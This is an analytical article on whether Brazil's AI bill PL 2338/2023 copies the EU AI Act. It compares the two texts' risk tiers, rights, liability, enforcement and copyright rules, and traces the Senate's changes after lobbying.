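# Is Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, a copy of the EU AI Act?

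## What is the bill, and what did it take from the EU AI Act?

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's general bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, puts duties on the companies and public bodies that build or use riskier systems, and gives rights to the people those systems affect. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the original bill in May 2023. The Senate passed a much-changed version, the Senate text, on 10 December 2024. In early December 2026, the bill was still pending in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. The foreign law it most resembles is the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which has been in force since August 2024. Critics often call the bill a copy of that law.

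### Who says "copy"?

Pedro Ramos, who teaches at the business school Ibmec and runs the media and technology practice of the law firm Baptista Luz, called the original bill's model "extremely similar" to the European one. He made the comparison in RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an article he wrote after the Senate agreed on 15 August 2023 to set up a committee on AI. He also asked whether Brazil would once again "tropicalise" a European experience in a makeshift way.

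Ramos thought the drafters had reflected too little on how the model would work in Brazil, and that the country risked becoming a guinea pig for rules whose effects nobody had tested. He did not use the word "copy", and imitation itself was not quite his objection. He called the original bill the most complete of the four then before the Senate, and praised its provisions on banned uses, which are among its most European, as an excellent basis for debate. He also has an interest in the matter, since he advises technology clients and sits on the advisory board of the Brazilian arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry association.

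*Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), by the think tank ITS Rio, compares the duties in the EU AI Act with those in the version of the bill now in the Chamber. It refers to the two laws' "similar structure" and does not criticize the resemblance. Similarity alone does not show that Brazil copied the EU law. To settle that, one has to know when the Brazilians wrote their text and what was under discussion in Brussels at the time.

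### How the bill came about

The Chamber had already passed an AI bill, PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, which laid down little more than foundations, principles and guidelines. Even Ramos, who thinks the 2023 bill far too detailed, found PL 21/2020 vague, with little on bias and nothing on excessive risks. According to The Brazilian Report, senators worried that the bill was moving too fast and was not robust enough, so they asked a panel of legal experts for a replacement.

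That panel was the eighteen-member Commission of Jurists, which Pacheco created on 17 February 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, chaired it, and the jurist Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the draft. According to the justification attached to the original bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), the commission heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written submissions, and asked the Senate's research staff for a study of AI regulation in more than thirty countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

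The bill's articles suggest that the drafters relied mainly on EU law, although Pacheco's justification presents the commission's survey as worldwide and mentions neither the European Union nor its AI Act. The only international instrument the justification names as a source is the Inter-American Convention against Racism, from which the drafters took their definitions of discrimination.

The commission delivered its report and a draft law on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced the draft in May 2023. The Senate's temporary committee on AI had a limit of 120 days, according to the Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), but took almost sixteen months. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, produced a series of substitute texts (full rewrites of the bill) between June and December 2024.

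The Senate passed the last of them on 10 December 2024 by symbolic vote, without a formal count. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* lists three senators who spoke against. The official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

The bill has stayed in the Chamber. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote, partly because the rapporteur there, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until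 after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Headlines from early December 2026 about the Chamber approving "regulation of big tech" refer to a different bill. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) describes that bill as a competition measure meant to stop large platforms from favouring their own products.

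### How the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk

How strictly the EU AI Act regulates a system depends on what the system is for. The Act bans some practices, such as manipulating people into harming themselves. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems if they meet a long list of conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. A lighter tier of rules requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. All other systems, from spam filters to video games, face almost no new duties.

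General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, fit this scheme badly because they have no single purpose. The Act has separate rules for them, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose that risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

The Brazilian bill has the same two upper tiers as the EU AI Act, which it calls excessive risk (banned) and high risk. Unlike the Act, it gives some rights to everyone an AI system affects, whatever the system's tier.

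### Which European text could the drafters have followed?

The EU AI Act was still a proposal when the Commission of Jurists delivered its report on 6 December 2022, so the jurists had no finished law to copy. The European Commission had published the proposal in April 2021. The member states' governments had been circulating their own rewrites in the Council of the EU, and they settled their joint position the same day the jurists delivered their report. The European Parliament voted on its position in June 2023, a month after Pacheco introduced the bill, and negotiators reached the final deal that December.

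The possible EU sources are therefore the 2021 proposal and the Council's working drafts, and the original bill shows traces of both. The 2021 proposal defined AI through a list of techniques in an annex. The original bill instead describes a system that infers how to reach "a given set of objectives" through machine learning "and/or" logic and knowledge representation, using data from machines or humans. This wording nearly matches the Council's 2022 drafts. The end of the bill's definition, about influencing "virtual or real" environments, goes back to a definition the OECD adopted in 2019.

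By late 2024 the Senate could consult the finished EU AI Act. The best guide to how it used the Act is the draft that the rapporteur, Gomes, submitted on 3 December 2024, his *Complementação de Voto*. The Senate passed a slightly different text. According to the Senado Federal's log, two days later Gomes accepted an amendment on online content that he had just rejected, and the plenary adjusted the wording of Article 44. The log may omit smaller edits, but for the articles compared below, the draft is probably close to what passed.

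| Shared element | Original bill (2023) | Senate draft (3 Dec. 2024) | EU AI Act | Where the likeness lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Arts. 14–15 | Art. 13 | Art. 5 | Wording in 2023, looser in 2024 |
| High-risk list | Art. 17 | Art. 14 | Art. 6, Annex III | Wording |
| Supply-chain roles | Art. 4 | Arts. 4, 18 | Arts. 3, 16, 23–26 | Wording of the definitions; structure of the duties |
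| Documentation and testing | Arts. 19–20 | Arts. 8, 18 | Arts. 9–15 | Structure; wording on human oversight |
| General-purpose models | Art. 13 §1 only | Arts. 29–32 | Arts. 51–55 | General idea |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Arts. 38–41 | Art. 55 | Art. 57 | General idea; wording in one article |

### Banned uses

The original bill bans subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit the weaknesses of specific groups, and social scoring by the state. These are the first three bans in the 2021 proposal, in the same order. The original bill's examples of what makes a group vulnerable, age and "physical or mental disability", follow the 2021 wording, which the Council had by then shortened, while adding social and economic situation. The original bill also follows the European pattern on live biometric identification in public spaces, which it forbids except to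 find victims or pursue more serious crimes, and then only with a judge's authorisation. As in the 2021 proposal, a national law must also allow such use and set its limits.

Brazil's bill borrowed a limit on its social scoring ban from the EU's 2021 proposal and kept it after the EU dropped it. The proposal banned the practice only for public authorities. The final EU Act also bans it for companies, but Gomes's draft of December 2024 still bans it only for the state.

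That draft's list of bans differs from the EU's. It bans autonomous weapons and systems that facilitate child sexual abuse material, neither of which was on the EU's list as adopted in 2024. The weapons ban fits poorly with the same draft's exemption for systems built and used solely for national defence. Both bans remain in the Senate text, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview by the law firm Campos Thomaz. The Gomes draft also omits some of the EU's bans. For example, the EU generally bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, while the Gomes draft treats emotion recognition as high risk.

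### The high-risk list

The word "copy" best fits the original bill's list of fourteen high-risk purposes, several of which are translated from the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. One covers police analysis of crimes by searching large and complex data sets, "related or unrelated", in different sources or formats, to identify "unknown patterns" or discover "hidden relationships". The proposal has the same item with the same qualifiers. The item on employment runs from screening candidates to allocating tasks and ends with "access to self-employment", a phrase from the heading of the proposal's employment section.

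The bill's vocabulary is also evidence that it drew on the EU Act. Brazilian law calls a human being a *pessoa natural*, and so does most of the original bill. But parts of the high-risk list use *pessoas singulares*, the term in Portugal's law and in the official Portuguese versions of EU texts. This is hard to explain unless someone was working from the European document.

Some items in the Brazilian list are not translations. The drafters had to name autonomous vehicles and medical applications because the bill has no equivalent of the EU's route through product-safety law.

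The Senate later shortened the list to twelve items, and its draft contains borrowings from two different periods. It keeps police crime analysis, which the Council had struck from the European list in 2022 and which the final Act does not include as a separate item. Gomes also exempts systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", an exception that entered the European law with the deal of December 2023. So the borrowing continued after the jurists finished their work, but nobody systematically updated the older borrowings.

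### Duties along the supply chain

The bill and the EU AI Act both divide responsibility between those who make a system and those who put it to use. The original bill has two roles, the supplier and the operator, and defines them almost exactly as the 2021 proposal defined "provider" and "user", including the exception for personal, non-professional use. Gomes's draft has three roles: developer, distributor and deployer. The bill calls them all "AI agents", a term that does not refer here to autonomous software. As in Europe, a deployer who substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the developer's duties.

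ITS Rio compared these roles with the European ones and found direct equivalents for developer and deployer, a looser one for distributor, and none for the EU's importer. Of the 43 duties it counted in the EU Act, 41 apply to the provider, whereas half of the 68 it counted in the Brazilian text apply to all three roles at once.

The totals call for some caution. ITS Rio describes the study as preliminary, and it counts each clause or sub-clause separately, so one obligation split into six lettered sub-clauses is counted six times. It also counts the preliminary risk assessment as a duty, although under Gomes's draft a company only "may" carry one out. The distribution of duties is more informative than the total, and it does not look copied from the EU Act.

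### Documentation, testing and human oversight

For high-risk systems, the original bill requires technical documentation, automatic logs, tests of accuracy and robustness, data management to counter bias, and information that lets people interpret the results. The EU AI Act has an article on each of these, so the structure matches closely. But the Brazilian drafters mostly used their own wording, including in a provision for a diverse development team.

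Human oversight is the exception. The original bill lists five things a human overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, and interrupt it. The EU's 2021 proposal lists the same five in the same order, in similar wording. Gomes's draft condenses them into one sentence and waives oversight where it would take disproportionate effort, so the Senate moved away from the EU text on this point.

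The bill's algorithmic impact assessment may not have come from the EU, despite the resemblance. The original bill requires a documented study of how a high-risk system is likely to affect people's rights, along with measures to reduce harm. The EU's 2021 proposal had no such requirement. The EU added a fundamental-rights assessment later, after the Brazilian text already had its own. The EU version covers only certain deployers, mainly public bodies and some private ones such as banks and insurers.

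### General-purpose and generative models

The original bill has only one sentence on general-purpose systems, which requires suppliers to include the intended uses in their preliminary assessment. ChatGPT had appeared six days before the jurists delivered their report, and the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no chapter on these systems that the jurists could borrow.

The Senate added duties for generative AI to the bill after the EU had adopted its own. ITS Rio lists nine in the version now in the Chamber, including assessing systemic risk, documenting tests and remaining risks, disclosing training data, and writing usable technical instructions. Several have counterparts in the EU Act. A duty to reduce energy use goes beyond the EU Act, which requires providers to document energy consumption.

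The Senate took the EU's idea of a special regime for powerful models and its term "systemic risk", but not its test for which models qualify. In the EU, the term applies to the most capable models, with the computing threshold as a first test. Gomes defines it as potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights and sets no threshold. Depending on how regulators interpret "significant", a much smaller model could qualify in Brazil, or a huge one could fall outside the definition.

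### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company may test a new product for a limited time under relaxed rules. Both the bill and the EU AI Act provide for sandboxes, but Brazil's 2021 startup law already had them, and Gomes's definition reuses phrases from that law. The original bill's application requirements, including a plan for winding the project down, have no obvious European model.

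Under Article 41 of the original bill, sandbox participants remain liable for harm to third parties. Elsewhere the bill calls a sandbox either an *ambiente regulatório experimental*, as the startup law does, or a *sandbox regulatório*. Article 41 instead uses *ambiente de testagem da regulamentação*, the term in the official Portuguese version of the EU's 2021 proposal. The rest of the sentence is also the same as in the European text, except that it leaves out the reference to the Union and its member states.

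## How does the bill differ on rights, liability and enforcement?

Outside the risk tiers, the bill looks less like the EU AI Act. The EU Act is largely a product-safety law and gives people affected by AI systems only two remedies. The Brazilian bill sets out those people's rights in its second chapter, before the risk categories. It also has rules on civil liability and on paying authors, which the EU Act lacks.

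### What can an affected person demand?

Article 5 of the Senate text gives rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk level. They have a right to know that they are dealing with AI, unless the system serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. They also have rights to privacy and data protection, to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination, and to the correction of biases.

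Articles 6 to 9 add rights for people affected by high-risk systems, who can contest a decision, recommendation or prediction, ask for an explanation of it, and have a human review the decision. The explanation must be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time, though companies may withhold trade secrets. This wording comes from Gomes's draft of late 2024. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) report in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that the rights chapter did not change in the last stage before the plenary vote. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that helped draft the original bill and campaigned for the Senate text.

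The original bill gave people stronger rights than the Senate text. It gave everyone affected by an AI system a right to an explanation, whatever the risk tier, and let anyone whose interests were significantly affected by a decision contest it and ask for human intervention. It gave companies fifteen days to explain, extendable once, and required them to disclose which data they had processed and where it came from. The Senate text leaves the deadline to regulators. *Rol de Direitos* (2025), by the civil society coalition Direitos na Rede, also criticizes Article 5 because its duty to use simple, age-appropriate language covers only systems intended for vulnerable groups, even though many other systems affect those groups too.

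The EU Act gives individuals two remedies. Under Article 85, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not oblige it to settle the person's case. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the listed high-risk uses, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no other EU law already gives the same right. The Act gives individuals no right to contest a decision or have a human review it.

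Some of the protections missing from the EU AI Act are in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. When a company makes a significant decision by purely automated means, the GDPR generally lets the person contest it and obtain human intervention. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, also lets people request a review of such decisions, but the reviewer need not be human, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. The Senate text would therefore give Brazilians protections that Europeans partly have already. ITS Rio's *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia* points out that the EU Act is one branch of a large body of digital law and makes little sense in isolation. Comparing only the bill and the Act exaggerates how much less protection Europeans have.

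The bill and the EU AI Act both classify recruitment as high risk. If a company's software ranks a woman's job application near the bottom and a recruiter rejects her after glancing at the ranking, the Senate text would let her ask for an explanation of the ranking, contest it, and request a human review of the decision. She could also demand the correction of any discriminatory bias, and take her case to the regulator or to court, alone or as part of a collective action. According to ITS Rio, these duties apply to developers, distributors and deployers, so she might have claims against the software's maker as well as the employer. Article 10 leaves regulators to set guidelines on how people exercise their rights against each of these parties.

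In the EU, once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the employer would have to tell her that it used the system and explain the system's role in the decision. She would have to rely on the GDPR to get a human review, and her claim might fail because the recruiter's glance meant the decision was not purely automated. She could then cite a 2023 case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

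| What the applicant can demand | Original bill (2023) | Senate text | EU AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | Yes, in advance | Yes | Yes, from the employer | If the decision is purely automated |
| Explanation | Yes, within 15 days, extendable once | Yes, within a "reasonable" time | Yes, from the employer | If the decision is purely automated |
| Chance to contest | Yes | Yes | No | If the decision is purely automated |
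| Human review | Yes, unless impossible | Yes, subject to context, risk and the state of the art | No | If the decision is purely automated |

None of these laws entitles her to the job.

### Who pays for harm?

The original bill had its own liability rules. It made anyone who supplied or operated a high-risk or excessive-risk system strictly liable, in proportion to their part in the harm. For other systems, it presumed fault, so the company had to prove that it had done nothing wrong. Companies could avoid liability by showing that they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an outside event.

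This scheme may come from a European proposal that the EU never adopted, rather than from the EU AI Act. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that divided liability in nearly the same way, with strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for the rest.

The Senate kept a separate duty to compensate for a while. It was still in the preliminary text that Gomes presented in April 2024, according to Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Senate text drops it and refers to existing law. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, quotes the main articles:

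- Article 35 leaves harm to consumers under the Consumer Protection Code, which already imposes strict liability for defective products.
- Article 36 leaves other harm under the Civil Code and special laws. In deciding which liability rules apply, courts must consider the system's autonomy and risk level, and who the parties are.
- Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively onerous.

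Articles 38 and 39 keep sandbox participants liable and preserve the liability rules in other laws.

Article 37 is the bill's main new protection, and its closest model is Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD. The LGPD already allows a judge to reverse the burden of proof when producing evidence would be "excessively onerous" for the person whose data is at issue. Article 37 would require the judge to do so.

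Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, thinks the retreat from the original bill is a mistake. In her view, strict liability gave companies a reason to assess risks and document decisions in advance, and the Senate text leaves judges to work out the rules case by case. She cites a voice actor who sued over an advertisement made with Microsoft's Azure software, claiming it used his voice. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the voice was AI-generated. In October 2024 a São Paulo appeals court annulled that judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Mulholland also worries that Article 37 does not define how hard the proof must be, which could favour victims who can afford technical experts.

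The loss for victims is limited, though. The Civil Code already imposes strict liability for activities that are dangerous by nature, and Article 36 requires judges to weigh a system's risk, so a court could still hold the maker of a high-risk system strictly liable. Mulholland herself cites two jurists, Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who think courts can usually answer new questions about AI with existing rules. But victims would have less certainty. The rejected job applicant would not have had to prove fault under the original bill, whereas under the Senate text she would have to persuade a judge to apply strict liability or reverse the burden of proof.

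The EU AI Act has no liability chapter. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault caused harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after member states and the Parliament failed to agree on it.

The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A court can presume the defect or its link to the harm where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, much as it could under Article 37 of the Senate text. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the job applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, the GDPR or national rules on fault.

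### Who enforces the rules, and how large are the fines?

The Senate text gives enforcement to the SIA, a network of existing regulators that the ANPD coordinates. Zanatta and Rielli say its members include Anatel for telecoms, Anvisa for health, Anac for aviation, Aneel for electricity, and the Central Bank. The ANPD would write rules for sectors without their own regulator and represent Brazil in international AI bodies. A council of regulators would issue guidelines, and a committee of scientists would advise. The original bill asked the government to name one central authority, which would coordinate with the sector regulators.

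Zanatta and Rielli contrast this network with a centralised EU model built around the AI Office, part of the European Commission. That is accurate for general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises, but national authorities enforce most of the other rules, and member states may give that job to existing bodies. The EU Act puts financial supervisors in charge of many AI systems in banking. The bill's only real structural novelty is putting the data protection authority at the centre, a choice the EU left to each member state.

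The fines differ more. Pacheco's original bill limited them to R$50 million per infraction and, for private companies, 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. The LGPD has the same two figures, with R$50 million as the absolute maximum. FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?* gives the same figures for the version the Senate passed, and puts R$50 million at about US$8 million. But it presents the two limits as alternatives and misdates the Senate vote by a year, so it is weak evidence of how they combine.

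In the EU, a company that uses AI for a banned purpose risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts in each case. A group with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €700 million for a single banned use. If the bill's limit works like the LGPD's, the same group would pay at most R$50 million per infraction in Brazil.

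### Copyright: paid use against opting out

Article 62 of the bill, reproduced in *Indicação no 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026), requires any developer that uses copyright-protected works to publish a summary of them on an easily accessible website, while respecting trade secrets. The EU Act has a similar duty to publish a summary of training content, but it applies only to providers of general-purpose models.

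Unlike EU law, the bill requires companies that use protected works to mine data or to train or develop AI systems to pay the rights holders. According to BMA, a Brazilian law firm, this duty applies to commercial use even if the owner never gave permission, which differs from the logic of Brazil's existing copyright law. Zanatta and Rielli add that the amount should reflect the company's size and the effects on competition, and that rights holders must be able to negotiate collectively. According to ITS Rio's list, foreign owners who live abroad qualify only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

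Rights holders could also forbid the use of their work. If they do so after training, the company still owes damages for the earlier use. Research bodies, museums, archives, libraries and educational institutions are exempt from all these rules if they had lawful access to the work, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access, including for commercial AI, unless the owner has expressly reserved the rights. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. Owners who don't reserve their rights are owed no payment under the EU exception, but would have to be paid under the Brazilian bill.

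### Does the bill impose more duties?

In June 2025, ITS Rio counted 68 duties in the bill and 43 in the EU Act, which suggests that Brazil's version is more burdensome. Of the 68, 14 apply to any use of AI, 31 to high-risk systems, 9 to generative AI and 14 to the public sector.

To produce these figures, ITS Rio adapted a matrix that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made for the EU Act, and assigned each duty to a type of use and to one or more of the three kinds of AI agent. The 34 duties that fall on all three kinds include the 14 for the public sector. Without those 14, only 20 of the remaining 54 duties apply to all three kinds of agent in the supply chain.

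ITS Rio also counts each right as a duty, including the right to data protection, which companies must already respect under the LGPD. Article 18 lists documentation, testing, human oversight and bias control separately for developers and deployers, so ITS Rio counts these four duties as eight. It counts the duty to pay for protected works as four.

A company that does no work for the public sector can ignore fourteen of the 68 duties. If it also leaves out the optional preliminary assessment and counts each of these repeated duties once, the total falls to 46. The EU's total of 43 might also fall if counted the same way, but readers cannot check because ITS Rio itemises only the Brazilian duties.

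The counts in this exploratory study have changed since an earlier edition. ITS Rio's *Árvore* report cited that edition, which counted 57 duties in the bill and 39 in the EU Act. The bill changed between the two editions, but the EU Act was already final when *Árvore* came out, so the increase in the Act's count from 39 to 43 probably reflects a change in coding. Both editions support the claim that the bill is not a light version of the EU Act, but neither shows that it is 50% more demanding.

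### Is the bill less prescriptive, and applied after the fact?

In the best-known denial that the bill is a copy, a Folha de S.Paulo article titled *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) call the Senate text "by no means" a copy of the European law. They say Europe wrote a rigid text of more than 200 pages and centralised its supervision, whereas Brazil relies on existing regulators and regulates particular uses of AI after the fact.

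Two of the three authors worked on the bill. Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the Commission of Jurists, and Bruno Bioni, the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the commission's work. Their involvement gives them inside knowledge but also a reason to stress the bill's originality.

The Brazilian bill is arguably less prescriptive than the EU AI Act, if "prescriptive" refers to the level of detail rather than the number of duties. The EU Act has long annexes on matters such as the contents of technical documentation. The Senate text lets companies choose their own method for the impact assessment, within minimum requirements, and leaves many deadlines and procedures to regulators. How prescriptive the law would be in practice therefore depends on rules that regulators have not yet written.

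Their evidence of centralisation is weaker. They cite Spain, which created a national AI agency, but Ireland gave the job to more than a dozen existing bodies. They also point out that Brazil's bill would require an impact assessment for an AI system that decides who gets social assistance, but not for one that irrigates and fertilises crops, though the EU Act makes much the same distinction.

The *ex post* claim is the weakest part of the article. Gomes had also made it, writing that his draft moved away from Europe's "precautionary" approach because regulators could update the high-risk list over time. The claim has some support. The original bill required suppliers to assess the risk level of every system before release. According to DataGuidance, the committee text of December 2024 kept this requirement only for generative and general-purpose systems. The Senate also exempted most research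 and testing before a system reaches the market.

But the developer or deployer of a high-risk system must still complete the algorithmic impact assessment before the system reaches the market, as Bioni's colleagues Zanatta and Rielli explain. ITS Rio lists this requirement under Article 25, along with a duty on distributors to check beforehand that a high-risk system meets the governance rules. The preliminary assessment is optional but may be hard to skip, since a company must know whether its system is high risk to tell which duties apply.

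The EU Act also imposes duties before release, including a check that a high-risk system meets its rules. But most private employers that buy a hiring system would not have to carry out the Act's fundamental-rights assessment, whereas the Brazilian bill has no general exemption for private companies.

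## What changed after industry lobbying?

Companies won most of their concessions in the last two weeks before the Senate vote. The Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented a preliminary text in April 2024, filed full reports on 7 and 18 June, and revised them on 4 July. In July he rejected most of the new amendments that would have lightened companies' duties. On 28 November he accepted several of those amendments, at least in part, and on 3 December he made further cuts. The committee approved the revised text on 5 December.

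Senators filed 198 amendments, according to the committee's minutes (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). They filed 49 of these after seeing the 28 November draft.

### Who asked for changes?

An amendment names the senator who filed it, but rarely the people who asked for it. Press investigations fill part of the gap. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025), a data investigation by the news outlet Núcleo, counted 75 government-relations staff at 15 large technology companies in Brazil. Meta has the most, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big Tech Avoided Regulation in Brazil*. These staff work on every bill that matters to their employers, so the figures reflect the companies' overall lobbying capacity and are weak evidence of how much they lobbied on this bill.

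In March 2024, several senators, including the AI committee's vice-president, travelled to Washington and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as US officials and think tanks. Two of the senators then filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some in identical language, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*. The identical wording suggests a common author, but the only evidence that it was the companies is that the amendments followed the trip.

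The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) lobbied more openly. Brazil's development ministry told Núcleo that CNI had taken its proposals to the ministry and directly to the Senate, which did not accept all of them, according to the Pulitzer Center's version of the investigation. CNI also spoke at the committee's hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024. The other speakers on the agenda (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 22ª Reunião*, 2024) were a lawyer, the head of ITS Rio, and representatives of two Washington organisations, one of them the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. No trade union was listed. Senator Marcos Pontes, who requested the hearings, had also suggested inviting Google, the software association ABES and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

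Industry mainly argued that heavy rules would hold back innovation. The development ministry made the argument about investment, which it said needed more legal certainty. Brazil's federal audit court had also warned against excessive or premature regulation, according to *Parecer*, Gomes's June 2024 report.

Civil society groups lobbied too. The consumer institute Idec (2024) sent the committee proposed deletions from and additions to the spring draft. In December, Gomes thanked the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the civil society coalition Direitos na Rede for their support. He said CNI had "indicated convergence" with the text.

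### Social media and information integrity

The original bill of 2023 did not list social media recommendation systems as high risk. The Senate added them in 2024 and then took them out again:

- **June:** The list covered large-scale, heavily automated production, curation, recommendation and distribution of content by platforms that aimed to maximise users' time and engagement.
- **4 July:** Gomes limited this to systems that could pose relevant risks to the law's foundations, which include democracy and the integrity of information.
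- **28 November:** He removed "production" and changed the test to risks to freedom of expression, access to information and other fundamental rights.
- **3 December:** He deleted the whole item.

The deletion is the best-documented change. Gomes credited it to amendments by Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas, and rejected two others that would have kept or reworded the item. He called the item "excessively generic" and said the bill must never be used to limit free expression. He also rejected a narrower proposal covering only platforms that minors can use or that affect minors' rights.

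Rogério won a second concession when Gomes accepted his amendment 157 as Article 77. *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* (Rogério, 2024) allows only a specific law to set rules on online content that may affect free expression, including rules on AI used to moderate or recommend it. Rogério cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires restrictions on speech to be set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary. He argued that a regulator's own rules cannot meet the first condition.

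This is a reasonable argument against letting an agency decide what counts as harmful speech. It is weaker against the deleted item, which would itself have been part of a law and would mainly have required platforms to document, test and assess their systems. Waiting for a specific law also left the matter unresolved for some time, because the Chamber's president had shelved the main bill on platform content in April 2024.

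On 3 December, Gomes deleted risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. In a related change the same day, he deleted Article 31, which would have required developers of commercial generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release. That article also covered risks to fundamental rights and the environment, so deleting it went further than the argument about speech required. The bill still requires companies to report serious incidents that harm information integrity, because Gomes rejected an amendment on that point.

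Brasil de Fato reported that the deletions were part of a deal between government and opposition that let the committee approve the bill without a recorded vote. The platforms clearly benefited, but the minutes and Rogério's amendment name only senators. Núcleo also reported that Gomes turned down proposals from CNI and the private sector but accepted Rogério's. The opposition had its own reasons for wanting the change, so the platforms may not have needed to lobby for it.

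Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), published on 3 December, supported the draft of 28 November, which still contained the platform item. The organisation called the pressure from powerful industry sectors "extremely worrying". The same day, Gomes submitted his draft without the item.

### Credit scoring and other high-risk uses

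Gomes removed credit scoring from the list much earlier, and the change drew less attention. The original bill had included it, as had the EU's 2021 proposal. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, proposed removing assessments of people's capacity to take on debt, and Gomes agreed in June. In July, he removed a remaining mention from Article 15.

Banks had an obvious interest in this change, and Febraban later supported the bill. Neither fact shows that banks asked Viana for the amendment.

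A second change increased the effect of the first. The July draft let people demand an explanation and a human review if a system was high risk or had "relevant legal effects". Someone refused a loan might have qualified under the second test. Gomes removed that test on 28 November, saying this would tie duties more closely to risk and increase legal certainty. A rejected borrower would now have to rely mainly on the LGPD's weaker right to a review.

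The November draft also narrowed other items. In education, it covers systems used as a determining factor in admissions or academic progress, and it exempts student monitoring done purely for security. In employment, it no longer mentions allocating tasks or controlling workers, though it still covers hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation. A delivery app that uses AI only to decide which courier gets which order would have been high risk under the July draft, but probably not under the November one.

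### Who can add new high-risk uses?

The SIA, the proposed network of regulators, can add uses to the list if they meet at least one of several criteria. In July the first criterion was large-scale use, judged by the number of people affected, the geographic reach, and how long and how often the system was used. That month Gomes rejected Izalci Lucas's amendment to remove this criterion, but he accepted the amendment in November.

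His reason was that the criterion would impose a heavy regulatory load, because most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data. But the criterion concerned how widely a system is used, not how much data it was trained on. A small model that screens every applicant for a national benefit would have met it, while a huge model used by one laboratory might not.

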